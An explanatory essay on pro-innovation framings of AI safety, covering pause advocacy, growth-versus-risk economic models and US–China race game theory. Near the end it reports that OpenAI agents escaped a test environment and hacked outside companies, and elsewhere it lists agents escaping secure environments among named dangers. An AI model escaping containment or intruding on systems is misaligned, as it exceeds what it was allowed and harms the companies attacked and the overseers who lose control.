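# Do pro-innovation arguments for AI safety concede too much to accelerationists?

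## What is a pro-innovation case for AI safety, and what do its critics say it gives away?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Its advocates have usually asked companies and governments to accept some burdens, such as testing systems before release, reporting incidents and moving more slowly. Many advocates now add that these burdens are small, or even outweighed by the benefits, because safety measures help innovation, growth, adoption or national advantage. Arguments of this kind are pro-innovation safety framings.

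The pro-innovation case for AI safety has a clear appeal in the United States. President Trump's administration has relied mainly on voluntary industry pledges and on executive orders meant to sustain an AI boom, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), and Congress has yet to pass a federal AI law. Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces". Anyone who wants this government to act therefore has a reason to talk about growth and winning. Critics think that an advocate who presents safety as a route to faster progress has adopted the outlook of the people who oppose most safety rules, and will struggle to ask for anything that slows progress.

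### Accelerationism

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that most restrictions do more harm than good. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wrote that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", since AI cannot prevent deaths that occur before it arrives.

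That last phrase is almost purely the growth premise, the assumption that people should judge AI policy by its effect on innovation and economic growth. This premise often comes with the race premise, the assumption that rivals will build advanced AI regardless, so one's own side must stay ahead.

Some defenders of rapid AI progress take its dangers seriously. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, drew on a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell to argue that fast progress can shorten the time a society spends in risky phases. If safe AI is ten steps away, a society that takes those steps in five years spends less time exposed to danger than one that takes twenty. The argument works better where the danger grows with the time spent on a step than where it comes from taking the step at all.

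### Four forms of the case

One pro-innovation argument rests on trust, holding that people avoid technology that frightens them, so safety measures raise demand for it. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made this argument in early 2025 in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. Buchanan said early railways had so many crashes that people were reluctant to ride. Railways then adopted block signalling, which showed when trains were in the same area, along with air brakes and standard track widths. He concluded that "the right amount of safety action unleashes opportunity and, in fact, unleashes speed". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, offered a milder version in a statement to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). She wanted a federal standard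 that "sustains innovation" while giving the public "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use".

Cantwell has also argued for AI safety on grounds of national advantage. On 7 October 2026 she published a plan for regulating the most capable AI systems. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported her saying that America could lead the world by building systems "not only more capable, but safer and more secure". This assumes that safer systems win customers and allies, or at least that a country does not fall behind by insisting on them.

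A more philosophical version of the case holds that safety protects an open future, because an AI catastrophe, or a takeover by whoever controls the AI, would end the experimentation and competition that supporters of innovation value. Helen Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, therefore proposed thinking less about safety as such and more about "threats to a dynamic future".

The remaining form of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded frontier developer pushes its rivals to copy its good practices. Unlike the arguments of Buchanan and Cantwell, this one can work without any government involvement.

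### Toner's dynamism and Crawford's solutionism

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was puzzled that critics kept describing AI safety advocates as enemies of technology or as people who cannot tolerate any risk. The advocates she knew were early adopters of gadgets and comfortable with long-shot bets. But the critics were clearly reacting to something, and she found a name for it in a book from the 1990s.

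In *The Future & Its Enemies*, Virginia Postrel (1998) contrasted two attitudes to change, dynamism and stasis. Supporters of dynamism prefer an open-ended society, in which people create and compete under predictable rules and nobody knows the results in advance. Supporters of stasis prefer a controlled, uniform society that changes only with permission from a central authority. Both attitudes are found on the left and the right. Postrel also divided supporters of stasis into reactionaries, who most value stability, and technocrats, who most value control. Technocrats may welcome the future, provided that someone is in charge of making it go according to plan.

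The safety policies that trouble Toner are of the technocratic kind. She objects most strongly to a philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom imagined inventions as balls drawn from an urn, one of which might be a black ball that destroys civilisation, and reasoned that a general defence against such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. Toner finds a similar instinct in three more practical ideas:

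- Licensing. In 2023 some safety advocates wanted developers to obtain a licence before training a frontier model. In a stasist system, Postrel wrote, people with new ideas must justify them to boards and commissions, and a licence to train comes close to that description. Toner helped to run two workshops on licensing in August 2023 and concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.
- Nonproliferation. This means preventing misuse by limiting how many people have access to dangerous AI. It makes safety depend on someone deciding who may have the technology.
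- A small number of AI projects, ideally one. Fewer projects would find it easier to coordinate near a dangerous threshold, and a government would find it easier to watch them. The price is a great concentration of power, and Toner notes that advocates usually leave the question of what happens after the single project "wins" for later.

She contrasts these with Postrel's five criteria for dynamist rules. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, permit credible and enforceable commitments, protect criticism and feedback, and leave room for competing sets of narrower rules. Transparency requirements fit these criteria well because, when a developer has to publish what it knows about its models, outsiders can act on the information, hold the company to its promises and criticise it. Toner thinks whistleblower protections meet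 the same criteria. Third-party audits help to make commitments credible, and because several auditors can operate at once, audits can also form one of Postrel's competing sets of rules. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, also fit well, although Toner would put "some precautionary friction" before the open release of a frontier model.

Centralised control fails because it removes the experiments and criticism through which a society discovers its mistakes. Toner still considers the dangers real. She defines dynamism to include human agency, so a world in which AI systems invent and trade at great speed while humans are dead or powerless would not count. Catastrophic misuse and AI systems that pursue their own aims could be "game over for dynamism", but a society that hands all power to one project to avoid these dangers has also failed.

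She admits that she has no full solution, and her essay offers little to readers who think superhuman AI is a black ball. In a note, she writes that humanity is probably doomed if black balls exist, but she suspects that most dangerous technologies are a shade of grey, with the outcome depending on many social factors. She also does not discuss a halt to AI development, which would presumably need the sort of central enforcement she distrusts.

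Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress, a group that studies and promotes technological progress, had made a related case two years earlier. Toner writes largely about the safety community and its habits, while Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), addressed people who love technology and want to dismiss the whole subject of AI safety. He sees safety as one of the products of progress and recommended "solutionism", which means admitting the risks, looking for them eagerly, and solving them, as engineers did with seat belts and doctors did with clinical trials.

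Crawford also had a tactical reason. He argued that the public was already worried, so if nobody offered a plan that let AI development continue, politicians would adopt some other plan. He feared an agency that required proof of safety before approval, which he thought could stall AI progress for decades, as had happened with nuclear power. Like Buchanan, he used the railways as an example, but he drew a very different lesson. He cited a commentator in 1820s Britain who, before any passenger locomotive service existed, hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

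### Three depths of concession

Critics who say that such arguments concede too much may mean that an advocate borrows the audience's words, accepts its premise for the sake of argument, or adopts its goal. A law requiring frontier developers to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities before release can illustrate the differences.

An advocate who borrows only the language of innovation wants the testing law because an untested model might help somebody build a weapon or might escape its developer's control. She tells a senator who cares about leadership that America leads by building safer systems, but her own reasons have not changed. She would still want the law if testing delayed every release by six months.

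Cantwell's framework reads most naturally as a case for safety, with competitiveness as an added benefit. She wants government and independent experts to test models continuously, and audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release the models covered by the rules. The dangers she names, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and autonomous agents escaping from secure test environments, would justify testing without any appeal to national leadership. She also put competitiveness last at a hearing on the subject, where, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she spoke of security layers "to protect our citizens and our nation and to advance our competitiveness". Outsiders can't be sure of her priorities, since a politician who had adopted national advantage as a goal might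 say the same thing.

An advocate goes further when she accepts a premise for the sake of argument. She tells a growth-minded listener that even if growth is all that matters, the listener should want testing, because one disaster could turn the public against AI for a generation. This is an ordinary and honest way to argue, and she has not endorsed the premise. But her case now depends on the factual claim that testing helps growth overall. If the listener shows that testing reduces growth overall, she must either give up or offer the reasons she had held back.

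Cantwell may also get a weaker law than she wanted. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), which assessed her plan from a free-market position, approved of her reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, largely because companies are usually free to ignore its guidance. Cato also wanted any international approach to be one that "allows innovation to flourish". By that standard, a voluntary test is better than a compulsory one unless someone can show that compulsion helps innovation.

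An advocate who has accepted the accelerationists' goal supports testing only as far as it speeds adoption. She will want tests that reassure customers and finish quickly. She will have little use for a test that could keep a profitable model off the market for years, however dangerous the model, unless the danger also threatens the industry. She would object to the law because of the six-month delay, which did not trouble the advocate who only borrowed the accelerationists' language.

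Crawford and Toner, who offer the fuller theories, don't fit this scheme well. Crawford openly holds the goal of progress and wants safety work done "not in order to slow or stop progress". But he started with that goal, so he gave up no earlier aim to adopt it. Toner shares the dynamist's goal but includes human agency in it, so an accelerationist who accepted her version would be the one conceding something, because they would have to care about losing control of AI.

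Anthropic and Cantwell can both say that they favour mandatory testing, but the details of a testing law matter as much as the speech that introduces it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which CNA described in October 2026. Developers would have to test their frontier models and submit to independent evaluation, but the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override, or preempt, certain state laws.

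### The critics and their four charges

The sharpest objections come from people who want a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, usually by law or treaty and until stated conditions are met. They include PauseAI, a protest movement, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. One of their fears is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable successors with less and less human work. A pause goes further than pacing, the word developers adopted in 2026 for slowing, but not stopping, frontier work so that safety research can keep up.

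Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, called for an "indefinite global pause" in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She started campaigning in 2023, when polls persuaded her that the Overton window (the range of policies politicians can endorse without seeming extreme) had moved. Some safety advocates told her that confronting the companies would hurt other groups that needed good relations with them. They were worried about a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

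AI ethics scholars, who study present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, make a different criticism. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023), wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet across, accelerationism would lie about an inch from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work. AI ethics would be some three feet away from both. Critics of corporate power often share the suspicion that the two movements are close. The technology critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, wrote that effective altruists often want AI to arrive more slowly, "though they push for developing it nonetheless". Such critics also fear regulatory capture, in which rules or overseers serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

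Between them these critics press four charges:

- The growth charge is that an advocate who defends safety as good for innovation accepts the growth premise, and so has no answer when a safety measure would cost growth. Pause advocates and ethics scholars both press it.
- The race charge is that talk of keeping one's country ahead accepts the race premise and makes slowing down look like surrender. It comes above all from PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want rival countries to stop together.
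- The dilution charge is that demands shrink to what the audience will welcome, until only voluntary pledges and transparency rules remain, the latter being duties to publish or report safety practices, tests or incidents without a duty to meet a safety standard. Pause advocates and critics of corporate power press it.
- The marketing charge is that developers turn safety into a selling point, and at worst into safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary or inadequate work as safety work so that risky development looks responsible. Ethics scholars and critics of corporate power press it hardest.

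The growth and race charges have more force against someone who has adopted the audience's goal than against someone who has only borrowed its words. The marketing charge applies to both, because a company can put a borrowed phrase in an advertisement as easily as a sincere one. Elmore extends the dilution charge to testing itself. She says the companies have persuaded people that safety means advancing a model's capabilities and then checking the result, which "requires building stuff that you don't know is safe first". In her view, a law that requires tests before release leaves out the decision whether to build the model at all, however its sponsors defend it.

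## Does valuing growth leave room for slowing down?

If critics are right that defending safety as good for growth concedes too much to accelerationists, an advocate who does so will find a pause the hardest measure to defend, because it would reduce growth more than testing, reporting or audits do. After years of telling legislators that safety is good for the economy, she can't ask them for a pause without changing her argument.

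Valuing growth rules out a pause only if every measure must be good for growth, whatever its other benefits. Most people who value growth also value health, liberty and staying alive, and they will give up some growth for enough of these, so their view leaves room for a pause.

### The price of a delay

Suppose society would lose 100 units of value from a year's delay in frontier AI and 3,000 from an AI catastrophe. Someone who weighs growth against safety would multiply the 3,000 by the amount the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, then compare the result with 100. Reducing that chance from 10% to 5% saves 150 units on average, so the delay is worthwhile, but reducing it only to 8% saves 60, so it isn't. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance by 100/3,000, or about 3.3 percentage points.

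Someone who accepts only measures that raise growth would reject the delay without doing this calculation. Because the delay lowers output, they would reject it even if it cut the risk by ninety points.

Even a committed accelerationist can weigh growth against risk instead of rejecting anything that slows it. He might accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. On the figures above, he would be right in both cases. He will probably oppose most real proposals for a pause, but he could change his mind if the estimates of delay or risk changed.

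An advocate might try to keep the growth test by counting a catastrophe as lost growth. The test would then allow only measures that raise growth on average, disasters included, and a delay can pass it. This position is reasonable, but it counts deaths only as lost output. If AI killed a tenth of the population and the economy grew faster afterwards, the advocate would have no grounds under this test to object.

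The example leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It might do nothing if rivals carried on, or if safety researchers needed the more capable models in order to study them.
- A second year may achieve less than the first, so a case for one year is not a case for ten.
- A delay has costs other than money, including the deaths of people whom better medicine might have saved.
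- The loss from a catastrophe could be far more than 3,000. If extinction counts as the loss of all future generations and the figure is 300,000, the break-even point falls to about 0.03 percentage points.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for AI-driven growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and if it survives, it keeps the higher consumption forever. Jones admits that the 1% is "completely made up".

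Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth*

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. In the United States that multiple is about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The left side is therefore 6% and the right side 10%, so society should start. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

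How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists call gamma (γ). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, however rich she already is. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should keep going until they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a 1-in-3 chance of extinction.

When γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster and wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, the average American already has six sevenths of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could give. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even when γ is 1.

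In his second model, society takes the whole risk once, at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculated the largest risk of extinction worth taking for three kinds of benefit:

| Speed at which extra consumption loses value | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
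| Slow (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Fast (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even infinite wealth does not justify much risk. Longer lives justify far more, because the value of extra years isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. Accelerationists who want people to accept a serious risk should therefore emphasize cures more than wealth, as Andreessen does when he argues that delay causes deaths.

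The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, while most pauses would end once certain conditions were met. Jones did not calculate the effect of a temporary delay, but his equations can be used to do so. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, waiting a year loses about 0.2% of the value of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.2 percentage points. That threshold rises to about 0.6 points if AI would also double lifespans, and to about 1.1 if, in addition, γ is close to 1. Someone who would accept a 57% risk of extinction rather than give up AI forever should still wait a year if doing so would reduce that risk by two points.

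Jones left spending on safety out of his analysis, and he noted that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. He also treated a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse, as many do, should accept less risk than his figures allow. An economist can put growth at the centre of the analysis and still conclude, on some plausible figures, that society should shut the AI down, although none of this shows that a pause would make AI safer.

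### Could faster growth be safer?

Jones's models contain no danger except AI, so a society that stands still in them is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Each year spent with them carries some chance of catastrophe, called state risk. A society that gets past this stage sooner faces less of that risk, while one that stops there forever will eventually be destroyed.

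Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth may bring one about, because rich people gain little from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will sacrifice more for safety. Risk would then rise for a while and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their main model, civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Their optimism about growth therefore depends on the same assumption that makes Jones cautious about AI, that extra consumption soon loses its value.

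In their numerical example, today's risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, and it also implies that a ten-year halt in all technological progress would lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 points if it did nothing for safety. Since the chance of not surviving is about 35%, the halt would improve the odds overall if it made the later stages even slightly safer.

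A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised the related objection that if risk is low today and a very high peak lies ahead, it might be better to stay put. Stopping forever is fatal in the state-risk model, but at a risk of 0.1% a year, a society has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, which it could spend looking for a safer way over the peak.

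Speed offers less protection against what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. They place Jones's model of AI in this class, and Bostrom's urn is another example. A society that draws ten balls has the same chance of drawing the black one whether it takes one year or ten, and the safest course is to stop drawing. Speed raises the total risk if drawing several balls at once is more dangerous than drawing them one by one. That could be true of AI if each new model arrives before researchers have understood the last.

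Their result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. They give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while other technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. If the dangerous technology grows slowly enough, civilisation may survive indefinitely, but if it speeds up while the safety tools do not, the chance of surviving forever can fall to zero. This example is much like the proposal to slow frontier models while safety research continues.

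The wealth argument depends on governments acting on the public's willingness to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the best possible policy and acknowledge that a bad enough failure could overturn their conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one such failure, in which the values of a transformative AI are locked in before people realise that growth is raising the risk. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft described another, in which a country that fears conquest may spend money on dangerous technology however rich it is.

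Writers who favour speed have drawn much bolder conclusions from this work. Faster, Please! ended its account by suggesting that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, told executives that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves wrote that their result is no argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing forward the day when "regulation is severe". They added that if Andreessen thinks society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety, "it is not for reasons presented in this paper".

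A year later, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a revised version of the paper, concluded that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This counts against permanent stagnation, but much less against what most pause advocates want, which is a temporary halt to one technology while the rest of the economy carries on.

### Can AI be the one exception?

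Many pause advocates say they favour technology and growth in general, with AI as the single exception. Matthew Barnett, who opposes a pause and wants faster AI development, thinks this position will become less and less credible. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. If they are right, AI will eventually produce most new inventions and most improvements in living standards, so stopping AI would stop nearly all technological progress. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, a single technology that most others came to depend on.

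The comparison with electricity overstates the effect of the pauses that most advocates propose. Halting more capable models would be closer to banning bigger power stations than to banning electricity, because existing models would stay in use and businesses could spend years finding applications for them. A strict pause would still do wider damage. Many proposals restrict the supply of advanced chips, which robot developers also need, partly to train robots in simulation.

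The advocate also can't easily keep the growth premise by stopping only the dangerous kinds of AI. General-purpose agents that can do most human work worry safety advocates because they are so capable, and that capability is also why they could produce so much growth. A pause that exempted the most profitable systems would therefore probably exempt the most dangerous ones too.

Barnett wants his readers to drop the exception and accept AI, but pause advocates can take the same argument as a reason to drop the growth premise. Someone who says "I support whatever promotes growth, except in this one case" can defend that position while the case is small. If AI comes to drive most growth, the exception covers most of what she claimed to support. She must then give up the pause or admit that growth was never her test for what to support. This is why the critics say that nobody can accept the growth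 premise only in part.

The argument is much weaker against someone who only weighs growth. Suppose AI makes the loss from each year of delay ten times as large, raising it from 100 units in the earlier example to 1,000. If the loss from a catastrophe stays at 3,000, a delay must now cut the risk by 33 percentage points to break even. But the catastrophe would also destroy a much richer future, and if that loss grows tenfold too, the break-even point returns to 3.3 points. Jones's results give another reason to doubt the argument, since with γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

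Barnett also questions whether AI is unusually dangerous. He argues that farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers, and that people alive today may likewise lose the world they know in exchange for material progress. He would regard a violent AI takeover as a terrible tragedy, but he is happy to accept that exchange. Few people who call themselves pro-growth would agree, which suggests that they already weigh growth against other things.

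### Are the two mistakes equal?

Pause advocates can answer Barnett by saying that too little regulation is a much worse mistake than too much. Too much regulation delays the benefits of AI, but a later government can repeal it, whereas too little might kill everyone.

Extinction would kill far more people than a year's delay in AI would, even counting only people alive today. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 0.75% as many deaths as extinction. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Barnett and the pause advocates could agree on this calculation and still disagree about whether any feasible delay would cut the risk that much.

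Overregulation may not be easy to undo, as Crawford's example of nuclear power suggests. In the worked example, a one-year delay that turned into thirty years would lose 3,000 units, as much as the catastrophe would. Deaths during the delay would also be as irreversible as deaths in an AI disaster.

Regulation can also fail to prevent the disaster it was meant for. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the columnist Rikki Schlott quotes Oren Etzioni, a professor and AI entrepreneur who accepts that AI should be regulated but was "terrified" of what the democratic process does when fear leads it to regulate something that people don't understand. If fear produces a law that costs 100 units and leaves the risk unchanged, all 100 are wasted, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

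The difference between the two mistakes therefore supports a pause that has a plausible way of reducing the risk and stated conditions for ending. Elmore's indefinite pause is harder to defend this way, because the losses it causes accumulate every year and each further year has to add enough safety to justify the delay. An advocate who has accepted the growth test can use this argument only if she is willing to count human extinction as economic harm.

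## Does accepting an AI race rule out slowing down?

An advocate who says that America must win the AI race, but win it safely, seems to have granted that any American slowdown helps China. This objection is harder to answer than the one about growth, because someone who values growth can give up a little of it for safety and keep the rest, while a country that slows down a little may lose the race.

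In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which nearly everyone spoke this way. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said America had to beat China, and Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Such regulation could include some testing and reporting, but not a pause.

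### Vance and Cruz on China

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President J.D. Vance that same month in Rome, where both men had come for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (Catholic News Agency, 2025). Douthat asked whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because of the "arms race component". If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

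Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted this answer in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Some of his friends thought it was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue. The answer is also less hostile to a pause than it sounds, because Vance worried that China wouldn't join and gave no reason to refuse a joint pause that America could verify.

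Cruz goes further. Soares quoted him saying that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". He has argued this since at least July 2023, when he told Fox News that stringent rules would stifle American innovation and let China take the lead. A year later, he warned colleagues voting on AI bills that they would be "driving real innovation across the Pacific to China", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

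Cruz thinks nobody can stop AI, so he doesn't ask whether China might slow down too. "AI is coming whether you like it or not", he said in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, and in his view the only question is which nation wins. Government Technology reported that when Elon Musk put the chance of a machine takeover at 10 to 20 percent, Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". His joke assumes that people would still control the robots after a takeover.

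### When does racing pay?

Suppose America and China each choose whether to slow AI development or to race. The scores below are invented. Each pair lists America's score first, and higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if China slows, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. America then does better by racing whatever China does, and so does China if it faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term for the position of AI companies and countries in 2026.

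Racing alone scores 4 only if the winner benefits from winning. Suppose instead that racing carries a risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, and that this risk lowers that score from 4 to 2.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America still does better by racing if China races, but it now does better by slowing down if China slows down. A mutual slowdown is stable because neither country would gain by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, so America's best choice depends on what it expects China to do. If *p* is the chance that China slows down, slowing down is worth 3*p* to America on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is the better choice if *p* is above 50%.

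In both tables the two countries are rivals and each fears slowing alone, but the value of winning differs. Vance's question about whether China would pause too matters only in the second game, because in the first America should race whatever China does. An advocate can therefore accept that the race is real and still favour slowing, if she thinks that winning is dangerous enough and that China is likely enough to slow.

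The second table may even make racing look better than it is, because a country that slows would also suffer if its rival lost control of an AI. If we start from the first table and each country that races adds two points of expected harm to both countries, racing alone is again worth 2, but slowing alone is now worth −2, and if both race they get −3 each. America should then slow even if China races, since joining the race would gain it one point of advantage but add two points of expected harm. This holds only if a second racer makes the world more dangerous. American racing might make the world safer if American developers were more careful than Chinese ones and won the race.

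### Would anyone catch a cheat?

A mutual slowdown can hold even in the first game if each country can detect the other's cheating. Suppose America has a probability *d* of catching China early enough to resume racing before China pulls ahead. China gets 1 from cheating if America catches it in time and 4 if America doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement gives China 3, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if *d* is above one third. The agreement could hold even if inspectors missed more than half of all violations, as long as they found the others quickly.

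The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that arms control can work for AI. Inspectors can count weapons and check them against a cap, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete for the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy it requires. The institute also thinks China will keep trying to speed up, and so gains whenever others slow down. If so, *d* is low and *p* is close to zero, and America should race in both games. But chip factories and large data centres are easier to find and count than software, so an agreement might limit the largest training runs by monitoring the hardware. The institute and a pause advocate can agree about the rivalry and still disagree about whether such an agreement would work.

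Companies are in a similar position to countries, except that a government can change the rules for all the companies in its country, while no authority can do the same for America and China. A federal law that slowed every American developer at once would prevent any of them from gaining on its American rivals by refusing to slow down.

Many people inside the companies accept that there is an AI race and still want a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" and asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing. The claim that no company can slow down alone is a little too strong, because OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according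 to Axios.

### Does talk of a race make slowing harder?

In the second game, *p* is a belief about the other country, and politicians and advocates can change that belief by what they say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that race rhetoric is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages them from talking to each other. They added that competitors in an actual race might cut corners on safety, and that the winner's power would create further dangers.

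The second table shows how much the rhetoric could matter. A senator who thinks there is a 60% chance that China would slow should favour slowing, which is worth 1.8 to America against 1.6 for racing. If speeches about Chinese ambition lower his estimate to 40%, he should favour racing, which is worth 1.4 against 1.2 for slowing. Chinese officials who hear the same speeches will lower their own estimate of the chance that America slows.

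The most convincing objection to race arguments is that an advocate who says "we must win, safely" may persuade her audience that the other side would never agree to a slowdown, even though her argument doesn't make a slowdown irrational.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 manuscript, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a related argument in 2026 in Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*. He said it is hard to call the contest a race because American companies want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while China puts more weight on practical uses, efficiency and wide deployment, partly to cope with labour shortages. If Chan is right, China would lose less than Americans suppose from a halt limited to superintelligence, and might be more willing to join one. He also sees little trust between the two governments,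 which makes any agreement harder to reach.

Chinese leaders do use the language of competition. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. Chinese regulators also dropped a plan for blanket licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI, which Abiri takes as a sign that Beijing wanted to keep development fast. But they kept security assessments and strict content controls, and in 2025 Xi warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". This evidence leaves open whether China would accept a slowdown, so American advocates have no firm basis for assuming either answer.

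### Does deregulation win the race?

Instead of disputing the race, Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight in order to get ahead, and he thinks it needs three things to be true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't soon erase.
- Oversight slows development enough to matter.
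- Getting to the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty, lightly governed development takes away.

Abiri's best evidence concerns the first. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and in 2024 attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this partly to falling costs and partly to the movement of researchers and the open release of models, which let others build on a breakthrough quickly.

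On the second point, he argues that clear rules can speed up development by reducing uncertainty. On the third, he thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier and leave governments less able to control very advanced AI. A country that races without safeguards would keep its lead for a few months, until its adversaries had the same dangerous capabilities.

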